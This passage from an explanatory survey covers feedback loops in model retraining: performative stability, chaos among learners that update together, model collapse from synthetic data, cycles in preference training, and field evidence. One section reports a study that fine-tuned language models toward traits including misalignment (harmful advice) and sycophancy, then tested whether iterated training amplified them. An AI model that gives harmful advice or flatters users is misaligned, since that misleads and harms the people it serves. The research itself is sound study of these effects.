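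Under this formula, a temporary bias can have a permanent effect. Suppose the company hires only 20% of its staff from group 1 for ten rounds, which lowers that group's share of applicants from 30% to 24%. The company then switches to a classifier that ignores group, so q equals p on average. But 24% is below the critical 30%, so the share keeps falling, to 12% after another 20 rounds and 1% after 40. If the company had hired 40% from group 1 for those ten rounds, the share would have risen to 34% and then continued towards 50%.

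An equilibrium's region of attraction is the set of starting conditions that lead to it. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) shows how to find part of this region for training in small steps. The result applies to a local minimum of L(θ, θ) where, out to a radius r, the loss exceeds its value at the minimum by between c₁ and c₂ times the squared distance from it. If the slope of the loss is also well-behaved and its steering part is small enough, every model that starts within r√(c₁/c₂) of the minimum ends up near it, and some that start farther away may too.

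### Data that also drift for outside reasons

*Partially Performative Prediction* adds a source of data that the model cannot affect. In round t, the distribution is

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − uₜ)D(θ) + uₜPₜ

where Pₜ is the outside distribution and uₜ its share of the data (the paper writes α). Each round now has its own stable point sₜ, the model that a refit would leave unchanged if the outside world stopped changing. Retraining can no longer be expected to settle, but it may follow the moving stable point closely.

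The paper proves that one refit brings the model closer to the current stable point:

‖next model − sₜ‖ ≤ (1 − uₜ)ρ × ‖current model − sₜ‖

The stable point then moves to sₜ₊₁. If (1 − uₜ)ρ never exceeds some q below 1, and the stable point moves by at most Δ per round, the model eventually stays within about Δ/(1 − q) of that point.

For example, suppose a video platform predicts average watch time. Half of all views come from its recommendations, where watch time rises by 0.8 seconds for each extra second in the prediction. The other half come from outside links, where watch time rises by 6 seconds a month. The stable prediction then rises by 5 seconds a month. With monthly retraining, q is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the platform's prediction lags the stable prediction by 5/(1 − 0.4), or about 8.3 seconds. Without feedback, the lag behind a stable prediction rising at the same rate would be only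 5 seconds, because each model would be one month out of date.

Outside data also weaken the feedback. With ρ = 1.5 and at least 40% of the data from outside, q is at most 0.9, so retraining tracks the stable point even though the original theorem does not guarantee convergence. But a large share of outside data makes the stable point move further whenever the outside world changes.

The paper measures how well retraining tracks the moving stable point by stability regret. Each round's regret is the deployed model's loss minus the current stable point's loss, with each loss measured on the data that model produces, and stability regret is the sum over all rounds. This sum is at most a constant times the sum of the initial distance to the stable point and the total distance the stable point travels. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero if the stable point's movements shrink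 to zero, but it may not under steady drift. A model can have low regret and still be far from the stable point. In the coin example where retraining converges to the worst model, no model has positive regret because none has a higher loss than the stable point.

In a simulation based on 30,000 credit-card records, when the distribution of outside data changed at random every round, regret was lower if the share of outside data shrank quickly, but when the distribution stayed fixed, regret was lower if that share stayed large. Retraining on the latest data does poorly under random changes because one round's outside data don't help predict the next round's.

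Hardt proves a related result for the equation in which the mean outcome is a signal plus b times the prediction. If the size of b stays below some fixed limit less than 1, two sequences that start from different models approach each other, even if the signal and b keep changing. If these changes are periodic, the models approach a single repeating pattern.

Such a pattern can look like a cycle caused by feedback. Suppose a resort retrains its visitor forecast every six months. Hotels advertise more when they expect a busy season, so the number of visitors, in thousands, is half the forecast plus 10 in summer or 20 in winter. The forecasts settle at 33.3 for summer and 26.7 for winter, while the actual numbers are 26.7 and 33.3. The forecast is higher for the quieter season because the resort trains each model on the previous season's data. To find the cause, the resort could keep the same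 forecast for a year. The seasonal swings in visitors would continue, whereas a cycle caused by feedback would stop if earlier forecasts did not affect visitor numbers.

### Several models that predict the same outcome

Retraining that converges when other developers leave their models alone can diverge when they all retrain, so a developer who tests only the first case may wrongly conclude that retraining is safe. Suppose five navigation apps forecast the extra minutes on a route, and each extra minute in one app's forecast takes 0.3 minutes off the actual trip. If one app retrains alone, each refit multiplies its error by −0.3, so it converges quickly. If all five start with the same forecast and retrain at the same time, each corrects the whole error as if the other forecasts were fixed. Each round of retraining then multiplies the error by −1.5, so the error changes sign and grows.

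The forecasts converge here if the apps take turns refitting. If rain would add 10 minutes and all the forecasts start at 0, the first five refits give 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and 2.4, and later ones approach the stable forecast of 4. Each refit depends on the latest forecasts of all five apps, so the sequence is the same as when one developer with b = −1.5 averages the last five datasets.

Piliouras and Yu study learners that all update at the same time, but in steps instead of full refits. Their motivating example is a group of hedge funds that predict the same price and move it by trading on their predictions. With x for the features and θⁱ for the weights of learner i, the outcome is

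y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ¹ − … − λₙθⁿ) · x + noise

where θ⁰ is a fixed list of weights. The positive number λᵢ is learner i's influence, which could represent a fund's capital, and L is the sum of all the influences. Each learner updates its weights, which add up to one, by the exponential rule described earlier, with a step size η.

If no feature is redundant, there is exactly one stable set of models, and it minimizes the learners' total loss. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions and for any fixed influences, sufficiently small steps lead to this set from every start with positive weights. The learners may use different step sizes, as long as the ratio of the largest to the smallest stays within a fixed limit.

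The proof uses a single function of all the models, whose slope with respect to each learner's weights is λᵢ times the slope of that learner's own loss. A small step that reduces one learner's loss on the current data therefore also reduces the common function. The function still decreases when all the learners take such steps at once, but large steps can together overshoot the minimum.

### From stability to chaos

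Piliouras and Yu's simulations use two independent features with variances 3 and 7, and set θ⁰ to zero. A model is then described by its weight p on the first feature, and the stable value is 0.7. If all learners start with the same weight and use the same step size, they stay identical, and the update becomes

next p = p / (p + (1 − p) exp(20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)))

Close to 0.7, each round multiplies the shared error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). The following table applies these formulas to learners that each have an influence of 1, with η = 0.05.

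| Number of learners | Error factor if only one updates | Error factor if all update | Long-run behaviour if all update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | Converges to 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.58 | −0.89 | Converges to 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.58 | −1.10 | Alternates between 0.57 and 0.83 |
| 14 | 0.58 | −2.15 | Chaotic |

The ninth learner destabilises the system although it is no less cautious than the others. The instability comes from the error the learners have in common, which grows because they all correct it at once. Differences between learners don't cause the instability, because near the stable point a disagreement that leaves the total influence on the outcome unchanged shrinks to 0.79 times its size each round, however many learners there are.

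The last row matches a simulation by Piliouras and Yu with L = 14 and η = 0.05. Starting from 0.2, the formula gives weights of 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96. The weights kept moving irregularly for all 100 simulated rounds, and the squared error was also chaotic. With smaller steps, the weights converged to 0.7. Piliouras and Yu found both behaviours again when they estimated the slopes from samples of 10 or 100 data points.

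Piliouras and Yu's theorem guarantees Li–Yorke chaos when L exceeds a level they call the "carrying capacity". This level exists for any common step size if the two features are not too strongly correlated. To prove chaos, they find an initial value from which the weight rises after one round but is below that value after three. For a continuous function on an interval, this implies a three-cycle and therefore chaos.

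Both the proof and the simulations give all learners the same starting model, which reduces the system to one number. The simulations therefore describe one learner with an influence of 14 just as well as fourteen learners with an influence of 1 each. Adding learners brings the system closer to chaos only if it raises their total influence. If a new hedge fund took its capital from existing funds, L would stay the same, and so would the largest step size at which the funds' shared error dies out.

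## What happens when language models are retrained on their own output?

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and a growing share of it comes from earlier models. The feedback is self-fulfilling, because a model that overuses a word makes that word more common in its successor's training data. In the simplest version of this loop, successive models can't cycle, but they can keep an error forever or gradually lose rare words. Cycles become possible when people choose between a model's answers and the developer trains on their choices.

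### Perfect fitting and unlimited data

For each context, a language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose that a share λ of the training text comes from the latest model and the rest comes from a fixed real source with probabilities P*. Language models usually train on the logarithmic loss, for which the best fit reproduces the token frequencies in the data. The model after t rounds, Pₜ, is therefore followed by

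Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

Hardt points out that each round multiplies the error, Pₜ − P*, by λ. This is his equation for the mean outcome with a = 1 − λ and b = λ. If a word has a real probability of 1% but the first model gives it 5%, then at λ = 0.9 the next three models give it 4.6%, 4.2% and 3.9%, and the probability keeps falling toward 1%.

At λ = 1 every model is a fixed point. If a model gives the word a probability of 5%, the word makes up 5% of the text it produces, and the same is true of every later model. Retraining therefore neither increases the error nor corrects it.

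The share of real text can also shrink over time. Hardt proves that, if no round uses only real text, the error tends to zero exactly when the real shares of all rounds add up to infinity. With real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

### How finite samples cause collapse

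With limited data, a model trained only on its predecessor's output does change. Take a language with two words, and let p be the probability of one of them. In each generation, the developer draws n words from the current model and sets the next model's probability, p′, to that word's share of the sample. On average p′ equals p, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. Therefore

expected p′(1 − p′) = (1 − 1/n) × p(1 − p)

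The variance of a single draw is p(1 − p), which is zero only if the model always produces the same word. With n = 100, its expected value halves about every 69 generations, and eventually one word is lost. Rare words are the most likely to be lost. A word that starts at 10% disappears in 90% of runs and becomes the only word in the other 10%. A word with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, and if it doesn't appear, no later model can produce it. Population geneticists use the same calculation for the loss of gene variants in small populations.

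Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to such losses in a 2024 *Nature* paper, calling them model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of error that build up over generations. Statistical error comes from finite samples, as in the two-word example. Expressivity error arises when no model of the chosen kind can represent the data exactly, and approximation error arises when training doesn't find the best available model.

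Real text limits the damage from sampling. If a share λ of the n words comes from the latest model and the rest from the real source, the expected squared error settles at

p*(1 − p*) / (n(1 − λ²) + λ²)

where p* is the word's real probability. At n = 100 and λ = 0.9, the model is about as accurate as an estimate from 20 real words. A word can still disappear from one generation, but the real text can bring it back.

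According to the review, even a small proportion of synthetic data can also induce collapse. In the two-word model, however, the squared error at λ = 0.1 is only about 1% higher than with real text alone. The other kinds of error may be more serious, because they can push every generation in the same direction. If each refit adds an error of c to a word's probability, the total error settles at c/(1 − λ) for λ < 1, which is ten times c at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1, it grows by c in every generation.

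*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies this kind of loop in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. When only 10% of the training data was fresh, the models' output became more and more spread out. Sampling error alone tends to make output narrower, so this suggests that training errors also contributed.

### Replacing old data or accumulating it

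In the settings described so far, each new dataset replaces the previous one. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers are more likely to add new text to what they already have, and that this keeps the error bounded. Hardt's result for accumulated data, that keeping old data slows convergence, seems less favourable.

In Hardt's model, each refit matches the whole pool of text perfectly. Text generated by the current model then has the same composition as the pool, so adding it changes nothing, and only fresh real text moves the next model. Each round multiplies the error by

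1 − (fresh real text added / size of the enlarged pool)

If the developer adds the same amounts of real and synthetic text every round, this factor approaches 1 as the pool grows. The error after t rounds then falls like t^(−f), where f is the share of real text in each addition. At f = 0.1, as in the earlier example of refitting on all data with b = 0.9, reducing the error to a tenth takes billions of rounds instead of 22.

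The two-word example shows the advantage of accumulation when samples are finite. Suppose the developer starts with n real words and adds n words from the current model in each generation. When the pool reaches k times its original size, the newest batch makes up 1/k of it, so that batch's sampling error moves the model only 1/k as far as it would under replacement. The expected p(1 − p) is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/(nk²) in that generation, instead of 1 − 1/n. For n = 100, the total loss over all future generations is only about 0.6%.

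Hardt's result and the finite-sample results are compatible because they concern different errors. Hardt measures how fast fresh text dilutes an error already in the starting pool, while Gerstgrasser's result concerns new errors introduced in each generation. Accumulation gives each new batch less weight, which slows the removal of old errors but also limits the effect of new ones.

| Data in each round | Replace old data | Accumulate all data |
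|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, all synthetic | Model never changes | Model never changes |
| Unlimited, 10% real | Error shrinks by a tenth each round | Error shrinks like t to the power −0.1 |
| Finite sample, all synthetic | One word is eventually lost | Error stays bounded |
| Finite sample, 10% real | Error settles above zero | Error slowly approaches zero |

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse both kinds of error together. They repeatedly estimate the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution from a growing pool, without knowing which samples are real. The estimates converge to the true values under the same condition as in Hardt's model: the share of the enlarged pool that is fresh real data must sum to infinity over all rounds. Any constant positive share of real data in each batch is enough. If batches are equal in size,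 the real share of batch t can shrink to zero like 1/log t, but not like 1/√t.

If no new real data arrive, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its value after the first real dataset. With 20 real samples at the start and 10 synthetic samples per round, this error rises by 74% and then levels off.

The estimates converge more slowly when most of the data are synthetic. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, as it would with real data alone. If more than half is synthetic, it shrinks in proportion to N^(−2f), where f is the fraction of real data in each batch. This is the square of Hardt's rate, and random error in the first real dataset then persists as the initial error does in his model. At f = 0.1, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at f = 0.01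 it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much.

Identifying synthetic samples would help most when they are in the majority. In a pool of a million samples, 90–95% of them synthetic, an estimate from the real samples alone would have about a thousandth of the squared error of an estimate made without separating the two.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When each batch contained some real images, the generated images were always better than the first model's. Without real images, quality never improved, but the decline stayed bounded. Contrary to the theory, quality eventually stopped improving when a large share of the images was synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

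Researchers still disagree about how well accumulation protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites both work in which the test error levels off and a paper arguing that accumulation only delays collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

Accumulating data could merely delay the problem if every refit adds a fixed error. Suppose each refit adds 0.1 percentage points to a word's probability and no new real text arrives. After 100 generations, the total error is 10 points if the developer replaces the old data each time, but only about 0.5 points if the developer keeps the old data and adds to it. Under accumulation, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of generations, so it rises very slowly but doesn't stop until the word's probability reaches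 100%. If a tenth of the text added in each generation is real, the error approaches 1 point under either method.

### Iterated fine-tuning

Model collapse is a general loss of quality or variety. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether training a model on its predecessor's output strengthens a particular trait. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Most of the models tested were close to a stable point or moved back towards the original model.

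Each run began with fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples that showed one of seven traits: mystical bliss, misalignment (giving harmful advice), hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's share price, or misanthropy. Each later cycle used text from the latest model as training data. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers to 12 questions for the trait on a scale up to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score at cycle 4 or later was at least 15 points higher than after the initial fine-tuning.

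Two of the training methods trained models to imitate text. One used answers to users' questions, mainly with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the other used free-form documents, with four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each cycle started from the original model, so traits could pass from one cycle to the next only through the generated text. Traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for 20 cycles without growing stronger. Traits grew stronger in only 12 of the 270 document runs.

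The rare cases in which retraining amplified a trait were fragile. With 24 initial examples, superstitious optimism grew in some runs, but with 26 it faded almost to zero by cycle 6. When the researchers repeated amplifying runs on question answering with new random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts that reused the initially fine-tuned model, and in 1 of 170 that repeated the initial fine-tuning. Many models in which the trait grew also became incoherent, and one eventually answered almost entirely in emojis associated with luck.

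Sampling theory suggests why the amount of data mattered. In the example just described, each cycle generated only 30 or 40 texts, so chance could change the trait considerably. With 250 or 1,000 texts per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant. Traits can also fade when each cycle restarts from a fresh copy of the original model. If training moves that copy only 80% of the way towards its predecessor's behaviour, the trait loses a fifth of its strength in every cycle. Restarting then keeps pulling behaviour back towards the original model's, even though no fresh human text enters the loop.

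### Why preference training amplified traits

Roe and colleagues found reliable amplification with a third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to represent users who always prefer the newer model.

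In the continued version, each cycle started from the latest model and also used it as the reference. The penalty therefore no longer held the model near the original, and each cycle pushed it further away. If one cycle adds 5 points to a trait, six cycles add 30. If each cycle instead starts from the original model, the first 5 points are lost before training adds another 5.

The results largely fit this explanation. On Qwen3-4B, continued DPO strongly amplified bliss and superstitious optimism, moderately amplified misanthropy and barely changed misalignment. When each cycle restarted from the original model, amplification nearly vanished, appearing only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle. Even then, the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

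The researchers found no significant amplification when they continued training the latest model on generated documents without preferences, so continuing from the latest model was not enough by itself. With DPO, traits grew whether the rejected answers came from the original model or from the model before the latest one. In the second case, they grew because DPO extended the most recent change.

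Continued DPO is a greater concern than imitation because the models stayed fairly coherent while a trait grew, although their sentences became much shorter. The experiment does not show that real users would cause this, because the researchers fixed the preferences in advance and used at most a few hundred answer pairs per cycle. Restarting discards useful changes from earlier cycles along with unwanted ones.

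### When preferences go in a circle

If users consistently prefer one kind of answer, repeated preference training pushes the model towards it. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model may have no single answer to settle on. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that such non-transitive preferences can arise even when every person is consistent. Suppose three people rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward model that gives each answer a single score can represent these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

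Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that repeated training on these preferences can oscillate forever. They study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method similar to DPO, which sets

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(k × average win rate)

The win rate is the probability that people prefer the answer to another one drawn from a sample, and k sets the strength of the update. A share q of the sample comes from the current model, and the rest from a fixed source. The reference can also follow the current model, to a degree r that runs from 0 (fixed) to 1 (always the latest model). (The paper writes β for k, λ for q and α for r.)

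If the current model mostly answers A, then C wins most comparisons and becomes more common. B then starts to win, followed by A again. There is a stable point where the model gives each answer a third of the time, but retraining may not reach it. A single language model can produce this mix by randomising its answers, whereas the rock-paper-scissors fraud detectors needed a mixture of several models.

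Let w be the amount by which each winning answer's probability of being preferred exceeds 1/2. Close to the equal mixture, every round rotates the error and multiplies its size by

√(r² + (wkq)²/3)

If this value is above 1, models near the mixture move away from it and keep oscillating. Suppose each winner is preferred 80% of the time, so that w = 0.3, and all sampled answers come from the current model. With a fixed reference, oscillation starts when k is above about 5.8. At r = 0.9, it starts when k is above 2.5. At r = 1, every positive k causes oscillation, so weaker updates slow the outward spiral but don't stop it.

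Chen and colleagues also prove that the model converges from every starting point if updates are weak enough and the reference stays close enough to a fixed model. In this example, a fixed reference guarantees convergence for k below about 3.8. Sampling more answers from a fixed source also helps, because only the product of k and q affects whether the models oscillate.

When preferences do form a consistent ranking, the model can instead lose its variety. Chen and colleagues prove that the probability of the best answer goes to 1, even with unlimited data, if the reference always follows the latest model and people prefer the higher-ranked of two answers more strongly the further apart the two are in the ranking. They obtain similar results for DPO, and Roe and colleagues' continued DPO also used the latest model as its reference.

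### Have researchers measured these cycles?

Chen and colleagues tested their theory in simulations, not by training language models. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on several qualities. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the researchers picked one quality at random and calculated a preference from the scores. This gave 118 sets of four answers with circular preferences and 4,924 with the consistent kind of ranking described above. They applied the update formula for 3,000 rounds. Oscillations appeared across the circular sets and were larger, on average, when updates were stronger or the reference followed the current model more closely.

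The circular preferences came partly from how they were constructed, because different qualities decided different comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs circular preferences in a similar way from another dataset, UltraFeedback, to test whether preference models can learn them. Neither procedure measures how often people's overall judgements of a model's answers are circular.

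Other researchers have designed training methods to prevent the oscillation. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, note that several existing methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all past models. Using that average would mean storing and running them all. Their method makes a provisional update, finds the win rates against the provisional model, and uses those rates to update the original model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this two-step update removes the rotation that causes cycling.

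In the three-answer example with r = 1, w = 0.3, q = 1 and k = 2.9, an ordinary update increases the distance from the equal mixture by about 12% per round. The two-step update reduces it by about 10%, because it responds to the model's predicted next position. Zhou and colleagues prove that their final model converges when the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. Their comparisons of trained language models measured which method's answers were preferred, not whether the other methods cycled.

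*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results for real language models over three rounds of preference training. With one method, two benchmark scores fell in the second round and recovered in the third. With another, the average score on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 52.4 to 50.8 in the third round. These changes could be part of a cycle, but three rounds are too few to show that a pattern repeats. A model's answers can also cycle while its benchmark score stays flat.

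## How strong is feedback in deployed systems, and have cycles been observed?

The convergence guarantees for retraining assume that predictions influence the data only weakly and smoothly. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo call this assumption "patently false in practice". They cite field studies of dropout warnings in schools and rankings in online search, and a study of newborn care as an example of threshold-based decisions. All three measure how a decision affects people, but none follows a model through repeated retraining.

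### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time. The system labeled students high-risk if their predicted probability was below about 75.5%, low-risk if it was above about 81.5%, and moderate-risk otherwise. The department advised schools to prioritize high-risk students. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not prescribe what schools should do for these students, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did.

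If the labels bring students help, the feedback is self-negating, because a prediction of dropout makes dropout less likely. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, measured this effect by comparing students just above and just below each cutoff, who should be alike except for their labels. Comparing all high-risk and low-risk students would be misleading, because fewer than 70% of high-risk students graduated on time, compared with nearly 97% of low-risk students, and most of that gap is unrelated to the label.

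| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The 75% interval for the change from moderate to high risk (0.8 to 8.8 points) excludes zero, but this is much weaker evidence. Farina and Perdomo therefore overstate the result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* when they write that the Wisconsin study shows a discontinuous jump in graduation at the cutoff. An earlier randomised trial of a warning system, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, found a small fall in chronic absenteeism after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

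Even if the estimated effects are real, the average feedback is weak. About 6% of Wisconsin's students fall in the moderate band, which is six points wide, so a one-point fall in every prediction would move roughly 1% of students across each cutoff. On-time graduation would then rise by about 0.048 + 0.022 = 0.07 points, so the feedback coefficient b is about −0.07. At the upper ends of both confidence intervals, b would be about −0.19, still far from the −1 at which retraining on the latest data starts to alternate. This calculation assumes that predictions affect students only through their labels.

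The prediction errors were also much too large for feedback of this size to explain. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, the predicted probability of graduating was about 35% for White students and 60% for others. The system still ranked students usefully, but it rated White students as needing help more urgently than equally at-risk students from other groups.

### Search rankings

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a much stronger effect. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged Google and Bing search results before users saw them, for example by swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for users to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants used the extension for their everyday searches, and the researchers analysed 45,625 clicks,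 almost 99% of them on Google.

Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut it to about 16%. On pages with a shopping box, a result that lost first place and was shown alongside the box and advertisements received 66% fewer clicks than it would have in first place without them. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the participants may not be typical users, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place move in the United Kingdom.

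This feedback is self-fulfilling because putting a result first brings it clicks. In every ordering tested, the first result received the most clicks on average, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the orderings as close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked results only by their latest clicks, whichever result started at the top would tend to stay there, so the risk is that an early ranking becomes permanent rather than that rankings cycle.

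The clicks also reflected quality. Google's usual top result received more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there. A search engine could use random swaps like these to separate a result's appeal from the effect of its position. The experiment doesn't show what repeated retraining would do, because it measured immediate reactions to rearranged pages and did not retrain a ranking model on the clicks.

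### A threshold for newborn care

*The Returns to Early-life Interventions for Very Low Birth Weight Children* (Chyn, Gold and Hastings, 2019) compared Rhode Island babies born just below and just above 1,500 grams. Hospitals treat babies below this weight more intensively. Being born just below the threshold raised test scores in elementary and middle school by 0.34 standard deviations and the probability of enrolling in college by 17.1 percentage points. It also reduced spending on social programmes by $66,997 per child by age 14.

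The study shows that acting on a threshold can have a large effect on those just below it. This is not feedback from a model, because the threshold applies to a baby's measured weight, which no prediction can change. A hospital would create feedback only if it used a model's predictions to decide which babies received extra care. For example, a model fitted to these records might predict better outcomes at 1,490 grams than at 1,510. If the hospital then moved the extra care to the heavier babies, the next model could make the opposite prediction.

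### Jumps for individuals and jumps in the data

Farina and Perdomo claim that thresholds make the distribution map discontinuous. This is true at any model that places many people exactly at the threshold, as in the earlier example where everyone receives the same forecast. At other models, a slight change in the predictions affects only the few people close to the threshold, so the data as a whole change gradually. The distribution map can therefore be smooth around the models in use even if outcomes jump at a cutoff, as they were estimated to do in Wisconsin.

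Predictions for some students could still alternate from one refit to the next, as in the earlier example where physicians treat only patients whose forecasts are above a threshold. If a high-risk label raises the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points and each refit exactly predicts the latest rate for every type of student, predictions would alternate for every type whose graduation rate under a moderate-risk label is between 70.7% and 75.5%. The statewide average would hardly change, particularly if some types rose while others fell.

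If two search results have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the ranking model can swap them and move a large share of that query's clicks. Across millions of queries, though, the same change may swap few pairs, so its total effect on clicks can be small.

### What simulations of retraining can show

Developers often test a retraining schedule by running it on past records. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* did this for a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The first model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017, and the test covered 2018 to 2023. Accuracy, measured as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who was admitted above one who was not, averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. In *Optimising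 Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, weekly retraining also helped, and lowered the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.123 to 0.113 compared with no retraining.

Tests like these show how well retraining keeps up with outside changes such as a pandemic, but they can't reveal a cycle caused by feedback. The patients in the records had already been admitted or sent home, so the data were the same whichever model the researchers evaluated. A retraining schedule could do well in such a test and still lead to oscillation once doctors acted on the predictions.

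A simulation that includes feedback has to assume how people respond, as the credit-scoring simulation did, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Predictive policing is an example. Suppose police divide their patrols between two districts in proportion to the crimes recorded in each during the previous month, and that only patrols record crimes. If the districts have equal crime rates, any division of patrols stays the same from month to month. If one district has 10% more crime, the ratio of its patrols to the other's grows by 10% a month. If the patrols are evenly split at the start, the district with more crime has 72% of them after 10 months and 99% after 50.

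Suppose instead that residents report every crime and patrols deter crime. Each district has 100 crimes a month without patrols and 60 with them, and police send all their patrols to the district that had more crime in the previous month. The patrols then switch districts every month. In both versions, police use last month's records to decide where to patrol, so a simulation cannot show which pattern a real city would see unless someone measures how patrols affect both crime and the recording of it.

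### Cycles among people playing rock-paper-scissors

Researchers have observed in a laboratory the kind of cycles that game theory predicts, but among people, not retrained models. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), groups of eight students played versions of rock-paper-scissors for money. Each student chose one of the three moves or a mixture of them, and earned points according to how that choice did against the group's average. A coloured map on the screen showed which choices would currently earn the most. The experiment had 11 sessions, each with 25 paid periods of three minutes.

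All the versions had the same Nash equilibrium of 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors, a mixture at which nobody gains by changing. In theory, best replies should lead play to that mixture in the stable game, so that cycles die out, but cycles should persist in the unstable games. In the stable game, a draw earned 36 points, a loss 24 or 30, and a win 66 or 96. In the unstable games, a draw earned 60, almost as much as a win (66 or 72), and a loss earned 0 or 30.

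The researchers also varied how fast choices took effect. In two treatments, students could change their choice at any moment. The change was immediate in one and gradual in the other, where going from one pure move to another took ten seconds. In the other two treatments, everyone chose at the same time every nine seconds. One of these allowed mixtures and the other only pure moves.

Cycles were clearest when choices changed gradually. In sample periods, the group's average choice circled the equilibrium 10 to 12 times in three minutes. It moved in the predicted direction, and reversed when the researchers reversed the order in which the moves beat one another. When choices changed immediately, cycles were faster and more irregular, with more than a dozen in a sample minute. When everyone chose at the same time, there were no clear cycles in the stable game, but in the unstable game the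 average still had a statistically significant tendency to rotate in the predicted direction.

The cycles were larger in the unstable games, as predicted, but they also persisted in the stable game. Even in later periods of the stable game, the group's average stayed roughly 0.1 from the equilibrium, measured as a straight-line distance between the lists of proportions. In the unstable games, theory predicted a cycle with a typical distance of about 0.43, but the observed cycles were smaller than this in every treatment.

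Play in the stable game may have cycled because people adjusted in steps that were too large, the problem that damping addresses in retraining. Cason and colleagues calculate that, for one assumed level of accuracy in people's choices, play in the stable game settles only if the group moves less than about 30% of the way to its current reply in each step. At that level of accuracy, play in the unstable game does not settle, however small the steps.

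The Nash equilibrium predicted average play fairly well even while the group cycled around it.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Stable game, gradual changes | 23.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% |
| Stable game, immediate changes | 22.6% | 26.9% | 50.4% |
| Unstable game, gradual changes | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% |
| Unstable game, immediate changes | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% |
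| Predicted average over the unstable game's cycle | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% |

Play differed from the Nash equilibrium by a small but statistically significant amount in every treatment. In the unstable game with immediate changes, the average over the predicted cycle matched play better. With gradual changes, play was closer to the Nash equilibrium but still differed from it in the direction the cycle predicts.

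The experiment shows that best replies can produce lasting cycles outside a mathematical model and that averaging can hide them, but it does not show how often retraining produces cycles. The students reacted to one another's choices within seconds and could see which choice would earn the most, whereas a developer refits a model to data every few weeks or months. In this respect, retraining is more like the treatments in which everyone chose at the same time, where cycles were harder to see.

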